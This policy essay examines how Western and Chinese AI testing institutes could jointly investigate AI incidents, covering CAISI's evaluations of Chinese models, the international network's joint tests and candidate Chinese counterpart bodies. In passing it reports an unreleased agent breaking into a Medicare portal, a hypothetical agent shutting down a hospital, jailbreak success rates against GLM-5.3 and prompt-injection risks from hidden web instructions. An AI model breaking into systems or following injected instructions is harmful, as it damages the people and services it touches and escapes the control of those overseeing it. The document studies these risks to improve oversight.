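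GovCon Exec quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". To a Chinese reader, this turned a technical report into an advertisement for American products. CAISI's mandate makes the impression worse, because the centre is supposed to help ensure American dominance of international standards as well as assess rival systems. The assessments of named models on NIST's publications list since the centre dropped "safety" from its name all appear to be of Chinese models.

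CAISI's method is also open to objection, because the American models had the more favorable setting in both of its comparisons with GLM-5.2. CAISI switched off the American companies' outer safeguards when it measured capability, to see the models at full strength, and switched them back on when it measured resistance to misuse, because the public gets the models that way. It ran GLM-5.2 from bare weights both times, without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service. Each choice is defensible, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it without filters, but CAISI itself says that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

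Several of CAISI's tests, including those for hijacking and malicious requests, are also private. This keeps the answers out of training data but prevents Chinese experts from repeating the tests. The political finding about DeepSeek may not apply to newer models. The testing company Vals AI put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models, and *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports mixed results. A version of GLM-5.3 answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

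CAISI has published some results favorable to Chinese models. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it scored about as well as the American models in mathematics. Other evaluators have reached results similar to CAISI's on cyber skills. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier and, like CAISI, found it similar to Opus 4.6 on its narrower cyber tasks. Z.ai reported about 8.70 points for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the Japanese institute reported 8.34, and CAISI reported about 9.8, though CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task. A Chinese company and two foreign governments thus came close to agreeing on what a model can do without working together, though none of them had to accept blame for anything.

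In June 2026 it was unclear whether CAISI would keep publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took the report seriously enough to write to two White House officials on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On 17 July NIST (2026) published a summary of the GLM-5.2 evaluation, and the Kimi K3 evaluation followed six days later. If there was a pause, it was over for Chinese models within about six weeks. The most recent evaluation of a Chinese model is still the one of GLM-5.3, from 17 September, so there is none yet of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

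Speed also matters in a crisis. CAISI took a month to evaluate GLM-5.2 after its release, and about three weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 after Z.ai published the weights. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, translates the think tank's report but introduces it as a product of confrontational thinking that readers should not take as objective fact. Beijing might receive a fast American finding about a Chinese model the same way, however good the laboratory work.

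### The claim that attackers use Chinese models

Bessent said in November 2026 that attackers were already using Chinese models. This is plausible, but the published tests show only that the models could be useful to attackers. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working attack code step by step. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their tests were simulations.

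There is less evidence of actual use. The Japanese institute mentions a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model on cloud machines they had hijacked, but the news account of its report does not name the model. To show that a particular Chinese model was used to carry out an attack, a government would need to publish something like the agent's log or the copy of the model that investigators found on the attackers' server. Even that would show only which model the attackers used, and anyone in the world can download it.

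### Which incidents outsiders could explain

In the example of the American hospital chain, suppose the European hosting company had kept the agent's log, its instructions and the copy of the model it ran. Western investigators could then probably tell, without help from China, whether the cause lay with the user, the agent, a later change to the model or the original weights. They would read the instructions, compare the copy with the published weights, and run both under the same conditions. If other copies had the same fault, the investigators could warn everyone else who uses the model.

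If the fault was in the original weights, Western institutes could not say how it got there, whether the developer knew about it, or whether somebody put it there on purpose. A government that already suspects an attack would care most about whether it was deliberate. The developer's records and engineers might help to answer that, if the other side believed them. If the log had disappeared, the weights would show only what the agent could have done.

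Outsiders would learn much less about an incident on a Chinese company's own service, or one involving an unreleased model inside its laboratory. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was also an unreleased model.

More incidents would be of this kind if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. In a mild case, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that only trusted partners could use the model in the meantime. The delay was responsible for safety reasons, but an outside institute could not have rerun the model during those two weeks.

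*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what testers can do before they have the weights. The two institutes published their results a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the weights were due. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models.

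Such access depends on the company, which can change the model between tests, watch what the testers ask, or close their account. After a serious incident it might do all of this for ordinary reasons, such as fixing the fault, and outsiders would then lose access to the model that caused the harm. Western investigators would depend on the developer's explanation, as Services Australia did after the Medicare break-in.

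## Why China is outside the international network of institutes

The international network of AI institutes still consists of its ten founding members, which do not include China. The network seems the obvious place for Western and Chinese testers to get used to working together, which they would need to do because some AI incidents would take Chinese records and engineers to explain. Its members have run three joint tests of AI models, which gave them some practice at explaining each other's results that China has not had.

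### From Seoul to San Diego

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments signed a statement about building an "international network among key partners" for the science of AI safety. According to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, China sent representatives but did not sign. Signing had little bearing on membership, since Germany and Italy signed but take part only through the European Union, and Kenya became a member without signing.

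The US departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco, and the United States became the first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the opening topics as the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and risk assessments for advanced systems.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the network's purpose as building internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do.

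The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first good-practice guide for outside organisations that test models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice on choosing tests, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full ability, keeping logs and finding errors. Incident investigators would need the same skills, though the network has not announced any role in incidents. The network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

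### Three joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot test that American, British and Singaporean staff ran in October and November 2024. Each team gave Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems. The scores should have been about the same, but Singapore measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, even though both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers differently. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

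On a reading test, the American score was almost ten points higher than the British one. Both scores were accurate this time, but the teams had tested the model under different conditions. The Americans had written detailed instructions and let it reason step by step, while the British had given it only basic instructions.

The members tested two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, for the Paris summit in February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) explains that they asked the models questions about privacy, crime and other risks in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades and found errors, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. For a separate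 set of cybersecurity tests, the members agreed on the instructions beforehand, so they had much less to sort out afterward than in the pilot.

The third exercise was the largest and tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists participants from all ten members except the United States. In the part that Singapore led, two agents used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or completed a harmless task safely. The larger, closed model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller, open-weight one about 23%. AI graders disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

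Australia supplied the Mandarin results. When a fraud attempt was hidden in material the agent had to read, the larger model handled 31% of the English tasks safely and 8% of the Mandarin ones. This subset had only 13 tasks, so the model passed four in English and one in Mandarin. The test would be worth repeating with more tasks, and Chinese testers would be natural partners.

In the cybersecurity part, led by UK AISI, the simulated computers had faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed. Seah and colleagues think these faults may have made the models look weaker than they were. The Japanese institute had a similar problem with GLM-5.3.

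### Excluded, unprepared or uninterested

One explanation for China's absence is that nobody invited it, which is plainly true of the San Francisco meeting. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said that September that officials were still working out which scientists might come, so individual Chinese researchers may have been under consideration. Some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting China even to the Bletchley summit in 2023. CSIS recommended the network to Washington partly as a way to extend American leadership in AI governance, an aim that fits poorly with including America's main rival. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, the Chinese delegation there similarly thought the network was setting common testing rules for the West and shutting China out of them.

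It is less clear what happened in Seoul. China may have declined to sign the statement, or the organisers may never have expected it to.

China's lack of a national institute was another obstacle, but it can't have been the deciding one. In November 2024 the government had not chosen a national body. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local one, and Elmgren and Guest describe the two as competing for promotion to the national role. Foreigners therefore had to guess which Chinese organisation to approach. But Australia and Kenya had no institute either, and both received invitations. China is also still outside the network even though CnAISDA, whatever its capacity, has given it a body to put forward since February 2025.

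The remaining explanation is that China prefers to deal with AI through the United Nations, where it has the support of many developing countries. Chinese officials often state this preference. In July 2026 a Chinese envoy in Geneva, Shen Jian, said that governance within the UN framework would ensure equal participation, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). China's behaviour is more mixed. It attended the Western-led summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and in July 2024 two of its best-known computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly called for a Chinese institute that could take part in the network. In July 2026 China also founded an AI organisation that China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes as outside the UN system. The Chinese government evidently doesn't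 object to smaller groups as such, though it may well object to joining one that the United States and Britain designed.

Exclusion is the best-supported explanation for 2024. The explanations also reinforced each other, because a government that expects a refusal has little reason to build an institute on a foreign model and then ask to join. Chinese ambition probably matters more now than it did then. Neither side has reported a Chinese application since.

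### The case for admitting China

The case for admitting China starts with the importance of its models. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) named China as the most notable non-member near the frontier, and Chinese developers have come much closer to it since. Agreed testing methods are less useful if the people who test some of the world's strongest models have no say in them. The institutes can already download most of these models and test them without asking permission, so they don't need China to be a member to learn what the models can do. But these tests don't show how Chinese testers work or what results would alarm them, and in a crisis the two sides would have to find that out quickly.

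The next premise, that incidents cross borders, is hard to dispute, but it does not by itself justify admitting China to the network. It supports a fast warning channel at least as well, because the network has met roughly every six months and is not an emergency service.

The argument therefore depends mostly on its last premise, that experts need shared methods before a crisis. The mathematics test in the pilot is fairly strong evidence against the objection that Chinese experts can simply read the guidance the network publishes. Three friendly institutes met every week, used a public model and a public test, and still could not reconcile their scores until they had looked at each other's code and logs. A Chinese and an American team trying this for the first time after a hospital shutdown would have the same technical problems, and each would also suspect the other of cheating.

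A better objection is that practice on school mathematics may not carry over to a real incident. Nobody in the pilot was to blame for anything or had a reason to hide a log. Joint tests would remove the innocent causes of disagreement but not the political ones. That would still be useful, because after an incident a government first has to work out whether a disagreement is innocent or political.

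### The case against

Opponents of admitting China worry most about leaks. Adan and colleagues mention two kinds of information that could help a rival build stronger models: details of how a model is constructed, and techniques for drawing out its full ability. Testers of cyber or biological risks also handle material that would be dangerous in anyone's hands. These concerns are serious, but most of the secrets are held outside the network. The same paper advises against sharing unreleased models or companies' confidential data across the network, even among existing members, and suggests keeping national security methods among countries that already share intelligence. The pilot used a public model and public tests, and its results are online. In 2026 Canada's institute recommended publishing evaluation methods as fully as possible while withholding dangerous data and ways around a model's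 safeguards. A network that followed these practices could include a Chinese participant without revealing much more than it already publishes.

A related fear, and probably the hardest of the four objections to answer, is that allies would stop speaking freely. An American official might not want to describe a weakness in an American model in front of Chinese colleagues, and companies might give the institutes less access if they thought the results would be shared more widely. Separate sessions would solve part of this problem, as at Bletchley, where Britain invited Chinese officials to some meetings and held others without them. But people at conferences often admit in informal conversation that a test went wrong, and separate sessions can't protect those conversations.

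Some also expect China to use a seat as a political platform. Chinese diplomats mainly discuss AI in terms of help for developing countries and equal rights for all states, and they could press for these at technical meetings, such as those on how to score a test. In 2024 CSIS described the network as working by consensus or by opting in to projects. If it still does, a full member could hold up joint decisions. The United States also uses the network politically, so the concern about politics is more an argument against giving China a veto than against any Chinese presence.

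Lastly, there may be no independent Chinese tester to admit. If a Chinese body could publish only what its government liked, its results would add little. But some existing members would also fail a strict test of independence. CAISI is part of a government department whose head used CAISI's DeepSeek results to promote American AI, and the European Union's AI Office is a regulator. Independence would matter a great deal if the Chinese body were the only one with access to an unreleased model, but it matters less when everybody has the same weights, because other members can repeat any test with a suspicious result.

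### Observers, associates and a single exercise

The network could offer partial membership. Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers. Core members would vote and have access to everything the network shares. Associates would be governments that join working groups and see selected material but cannot vote. Observers would be institutions, companies or individuals who contribute to particular projects. China could be an associate. If the United States objected, a body such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory could be an observer without the Chinese government joining. Beijing might find the lower status insulting, particularly now that it leads an organisation of its own.

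Cooperating on a single project avoids the question of China's status in the network. The same authors suggest working groups with a fixed end date, partly to try out participants such as Chinese research institutions. If the cooperation goes badly, it ends with the project.

Such an exercise could repeat the 2024 pilot with two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, and a public test of agents. Each side would write down its methods in advance, run both models, and exchange code and logs until they could explain every large difference in their results. The pilot took about two months, so the effort would be modest. Neither side would have to reveal a secret, since anyone can download the models and the test. The two sides could also try to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Adan and colleagues class such a definition among the things institutes can share at very low risk,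 and the US-China incident channel still seems to lack one.

Chinese and Western graders would not agree on everything. In the third joint test, graders from friendly countries disagreed about whether an agent that unblocks a website is always behaving unsafely. If Chinese graders took part, that question would be about censorship. An exercise limited to software flaws would be an easier start, because attack code either works or doesn't.

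### Where China does have a seat

China's own organisation is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported 38 signatories a month later, citing the South China Morning Post. According to the same article, Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Some have tried to, such as Kazakhstan, which signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips and AI.

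WAICO's stated task is mainly development. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) says WAICO will help developing countries catch up in AI innovation, use and governance. The summary of its agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) also mentions safety, but includes no laboratory, testing programme or duty to respond to incidents. In August, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) reported that little was known about how the organisation would work. By November, China's legislature had ratified the agreement, but a foreign ministry spokesman still spoke of getting the organisation running, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026).

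The chair's statement calls for "crisis management and emergency response mechanisms on a global scale" against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. It does not assign this work to WAICO or anyone else. Still, the statement came from a conference that Xi opened, and Western negotiators could quote it to Chinese officials.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer United Nations bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and published its first report in July 2026, reviews evidence on AI and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Its members could explain to diplomats what an agent's log means, but the panel does not test models, and an annual report is far too slow for a crisis. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments that companies and researchers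 also attend. Its first session, held in Geneva also in July 2026, was open to all 193 UN member states.

| Forum | Who takes part | Technical work | Announced role in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Ten members, including the United States but not China | Joint tests by members' own staff | None |
| WAICO | 38 signatories by August 2026, including China but not the United States | None announced | None |
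| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reviews of published evidence | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | None | None |

In July 2026, at another UN meeting in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research academy under China's industry ministry, launched the nearest Chinese equivalent to the network's tests. The initiative invites organisations worldwide to pool their tests and testing capacity. An institute in the network could accept for a single exercise without China joining the network, though it would first want to know who would choose the tests and who would see the logs.

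The Global Dialogue is the only one of the four forums in the table that includes both the American and Chinese governments. The first session lasted two days, and the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. The second is due in New York in May 2027, and the UN has not yet authorised a third.

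## Whether China has a body that could act as counterpart

A Western tester who needed China's help during an incident would have to know whom to call. A good counterpart would meet four criteria. Its staff can evaluate models, so they understand what an agent's log or a failed rerun means. It can obtain evidence from companies, including records they would prefer not to share. It speaks for its government, so foreigners can rely on what it promises or admits. And it responds within hours or days.

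China's aviation regulator came close to passing all four tests after the crash of flight 5735. It had a laboratory, the wreckage and authority over the airline, and China notified the United States the same day. No Chinese body has the equivalent of all this for AI, and neither do the American and British institutes, though their weaknesses are different.

### CnAISDA

The founders of CnAISDA wanted to give foreign institutes someone in China to talk to. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, chaired the launch in Paris on 11 February 2025. *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an account from Xue's own Institute for AI International Governance, says the association has the Chinese government's support.

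Its members include most of the Chinese organisations that study severe risks from AI. They are Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies under the industry ministry: CCID, which works on industrial development, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The best-known people involved are Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computer science's Turing Award, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Another prominent participant, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI.

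The Carnegie Endowment's *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* is the most thorough study of the association and draws on dozens of interviews. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded that the association's main job was to represent China abroad, and that it did not appear to be set up to test models itself. They found no separate staff, research teams or budget, and thought the loose structure suited the government, which did not have to choose a winner among rival institutions. Geopolitechs had already described the association as a network without a secretariat or executive body. A few months later, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the three Carnegie researchers still found no dedicated staff or budget, but reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's powerful planning agency, had publicly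 confirmed the government's backing.

There are some signs of movement toward testing. CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field. At the same conference on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting for more than 70 people, including members of the British, American and Singaporean delegations and science officials from foreign embassies. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of advanced models. Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, discussed safety benchmarks too, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai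 laboratory presented a model for rating safety capability.

Yao told the meeting that trust would come from open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. A Western tester could agree with all of this, but the evaluation work belonged to member institutions, and the account of the evening mentions no secretariat, budget or staff for the association itself. The participants also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have, so that role may not be settled in China either.

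CnAISDA evaluates models only through its members and has no reported power over companies. It can represent China at a conference, but it would probably need a ministry's permission to confirm that a Chinese model had caused an incident. It is not known how quickly it could respond. DigiChina noted in 2025 that the main contact point was Tsinghua, and a university office is unlikely to have an emergency desk.

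### The Chinese laboratories that test models

The Shanghai laboratory is the strongest Chinese candidate on technical grounds. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's evaluation system, OpenCompass, which covers hundreds of tests. The laboratory also trains its own large models, so its engineers know from experience how a change in training can alter a model's behaviour. In 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI for managing severe risks, and it used UK AISI's software, Inspect, to run some of its evaluations. Shared software could spare a British and a Chinese team some of the trouble over settings that the network's members had in their pilot, though it would not remove the political difficulties.

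The laboratory is weaker on the second test. Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu, or that regulators have to act on its results. It also competes with these companies, so a developer whose model had just shut down a hospital might not want the laboratory to read its training records.

BAAI evaluates models too, but the United States put it on the Entity List in March 2025. The list bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. Conversation is still allowed, but with a subject as technical as AI, it is unclear where conversation ends and technology transfer begins. An American tester would have to ask a lawyer before sending BAAI the code to rerun a test. Other members of the network have more freedom, and Singapore has already worked with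 BAAI on adversarial testing.

CAICT has the best working contact with companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it invites Chinese companies to register for its safety assessments. As with CAISI's arrangement with American developers, companies can choose not to take part. CAICT's work is also relevant to incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes tests by a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, which found that most of the coding models it examined had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank gave medium-to-low priority to the risk of losing control of AI because it thought this unlikely in the near term. An American team that suspected an agent of acting on its own might therefore have to argue for that explanation before anyone in China tested it.

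The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, takes such risks more seriously. Zeng Yi leads it, and his group has built ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that covers catastrophic risks and the behaviour of agents. But Beijing-AISI is a city institute and cannot speak for the country.

Triolo thinks foreigners have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He sees a division of labour in which institutions in Shanghai build much of the testing infrastructure and those in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why. This is persuasive as a description of research. In a crisis, though, a Western institute has to know which Chinese institution to contact, and someone in Beijing has to be able to tell the other institutions to help.

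### CNCERT, the ministries and the emergency rules

CNCERT, the national emergency centre for computer networks, is probably the Chinese body that reacts fastest. In mid-March 2026 it warned the public about OpenClaw, an AI agent popular in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the dangers CNCERT named, including web pages with hidden instructions that could make the agent leak data, malicious plug-ins, and the agent misunderstanding what its user wants. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published its own guidance on the same agent. The state can evidently react to a new AI risk while people are still installing the software. But these warnings to the Chinese public about known weaknesses don't show how CNCERT would respond to a foreign government that blamed a Chinese model for an attack.

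CNCERT specialises in networks and software flaws, so it would need help to explain why a model behaved as it did. It already knows the people who could provide that help. Gao reports in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* that CNCERT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory are founding members of a committee on AI security, along with several AI companies.

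The Cyberspace Administration of China has more power over the companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes its registration system as the main official clearance for generative AI services. Developers of large language models must go through a security assessment, and the administration works with CNCERT and with emergency bodies linked to the industry and public security ministries. Unlike CAISI, it is a regulator that companies in its country cannot easily refuse to deal with. However, the assessments were designed mainly to keep politically sensitive material out of a model's answers, and contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Graylin, Triolo's co-contributor, that "safety" there still means security and control of information. A developer's file at the administration could therefore be complete but contain very little about what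 its model can do to a computer network, making it less useful to an investigator.

China's leaders have asked for an emergency system for AI, and parts of one exist. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, held a study session whose official summary called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". That September, CNCERT and the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It adds a system for grading risks and covers cyberattacks, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI. A later TC260 report deals with AI agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, it includes limits on what an agent may do and ways for people to intervene in a running system, and proposes eight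 new standards, six of them for the next year or two.

These documents give Chinese officials terms for describing incidents, and a Western team could use the risk grades as a starting point for shared terms. They are not a complete emergency system. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 17 months after the Politburo session, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still calling for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Chen also wrote about hostile forces that use AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict in China. His ministry has the authority and expertise to investigate an AI attack, but it would start by suspecting a foreign government.

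### CAISI and UK AISI by the same standard

CAISI easily passes the first test. Asia Society considers it to have the most expertise in testing frontier models inside the US government, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their models. But those agreements are voluntary, so CAISI cannot force a company to hand over a log. Other parts of the government have stronger powers, which the people who test the models lack. American prosecutors can ask a court for evidence of a crime, and the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, has used its export control rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

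CAISI is more clearly part of the government than CnAISDA is, but its position there has been shaky. Its founding director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned soon after the change of president in 2025. In April 2026 the White House pushed out a new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, a company the administration was quarrelling with. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. The reported order to pause public reports came two months later. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a promise from CAISI's director would still hold after that director left. CnAISDA has been steadier, at least in public, since Yao and Xue spoke at both its launch in Paris and its meeting in Shanghai 17 months later.

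UK AISI started with about £50 million a year and has had more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues' 2025 figures. It also relies on companies' consent. It is part of the science ministry, so it would presumably need approval from elsewhere in government before blaming another state. Chinese experts may find UK AISI easier to approach than CAISI. UK AISI has contacted Chinese organisations, whereas Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

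Neither institute has had to answer an urgent Chinese request, so it is also uncertain how quickly they would respond. CAISI's full evaluations of Chinese models have taken weeks, but the two institutes' first results on Kimi K3 took one week.

| Body | Evaluates models | Gets evidence from companies | Speaks for its government | Answers quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Only through its members | No known power | In talks with foreign institutes | Unknown |
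| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | No known power | No | Unknown |
| BAAI | Yes | No known power | No | Unknown |
| CAICT | Yes | From companies that register | No | Unknown |
| Beijing-AISI | Yes | No known power | No, it belongs to a city | Unknown |
| CNCERT | Mainly networks and software | Through the regulator | On technical warnings | Yes, at home |
| Cyberspace Administration | With outside help | Yes | At home | Probably |
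| CAISI | Yes | By voluntary agreement | On technical matters | First results in a week |
| UK AISI | Yes | By voluntary agreement | On technical matters | First results in a week |

In both countries, the best testers in the table have no power over companies. The Chinese government as a whole may be better placed to get evidence, because it already requires developers to register. The United States has a clearer lead body for technical work, since CAISI is one office with its own staff and regular access to the companies.

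### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for the problem that no one who can test models also has the power to act. Its argument is roughly that an agreement on AI safety needs people who can evaluate models, judge the national security risks, foresee the effects on industry, handle the diplomacy and get a decision from the top. Each government has people who can do some of these things, but neither has an institution that brings them together. When two presidents endorse cooperation, the result is "a channel rather than a process", because no office in either capital can turn the endorsement into thresholds, tests and follow-up.

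In Washington, the competition for the role is quite open. The Office of the National Cyber Director made what Asia Society calls a major power play to lead on frontier models, though it normally works on defending networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) has technical skill and much more influence, but it is an intelligence agency. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting since April 2024. The Treasury leads the talks with China because they grew out of trade negotiations, but it has a small staff and little experience with AI.

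The executive order of 2 June 2026 was an attempt to bring some of these pieces together. Under the order, national security agencies work with CAISI on a classified test of cyber ability, and the results help determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Some in the industry dislike having secret tests decide how the government treats their products.

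This probably narrows the gap for American purposes, because it puts testers and security officials into the same process. But it may make joint analysis with China harder, because the test is secret and the people who gain authority are those least able to meet with Chinese colleagues. If a model scored badly on the test after an incident, the Americans could tell Beijing the conclusion but could not show how they had reached it. CAISI would have to keep a separate set of open tests for joint analysis, perhaps similar to those it has already used on published Chinese models.

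Testing and authority are more widely separated in China. The testers work in laboratories and universities, while authority lies with the cyberspace administration, the planning agency, the security ministries and the army. Chinese testers also seem to lack CAISI's ties to companies and to cyber and biological specialists in government. The foreign ministry can talk to other governments, but Asia Society judges that it has neither the technical capacity nor the rank to direct the other bodies. The commerce ministry has export controls, but more senior bodies can overrule it. An official could therefore agree in good faith to share a log and then find that another ministry will not release it.

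### Is it bureaucracy or mistrust?

Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition are fundamental, and argues only that fragmented government explains why cooperation can fail even when leaders want it. Events since September 2026 fit this fairly well. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel that month, but by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it. Missing bureaucracy would explain this, but so would both governments' reluctance to commit, and seven weeks is not long for either government to name staff.

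The Western institutes are a better test because they also lack authority but mistrust each other less. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel a company or settle policy, yet they evaluated Kimi K3 together, and the network has completed three joint exercises. Experts without authority can evidently do a good deal of technical work if their governments let them, which counts against any strong version of the argument. For a joint test of published models, mistrust is a bigger obstacle than lack of authority, and removing it doesn't require reorganising a government.

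An incident is different because the decisive evidence may be in a company's private records. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory and CAISI trusted each other completely and wanted to explain why a Kimi model had attacked a hospital. They could rerun the weights on the first day, but to learn whether Moonshot AI had seen the fault before release, the Chinese team would need the company's consent or an order from a regulator that, as far as is publicly known, has never given the laboratory such help. Without either, the investigation would stop despite that trust. CAISI would be in much the same position if the model were closed and its developer refused.

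Graylin, who writes for the same Asia Society centre, puts more weight on mistrust. After talking to people at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he called the trust deficit "the binding constraint", because the Chinese he met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. He later says the first gap to address is that America lacks both a structure to carry out a technical arrangement and a political coalition to sustain it. The two points are connected, because Chinese doubts about American promises come partly from seeing American offices disappear and their heads leave, as the people behind the 2024 Geneva talks did.

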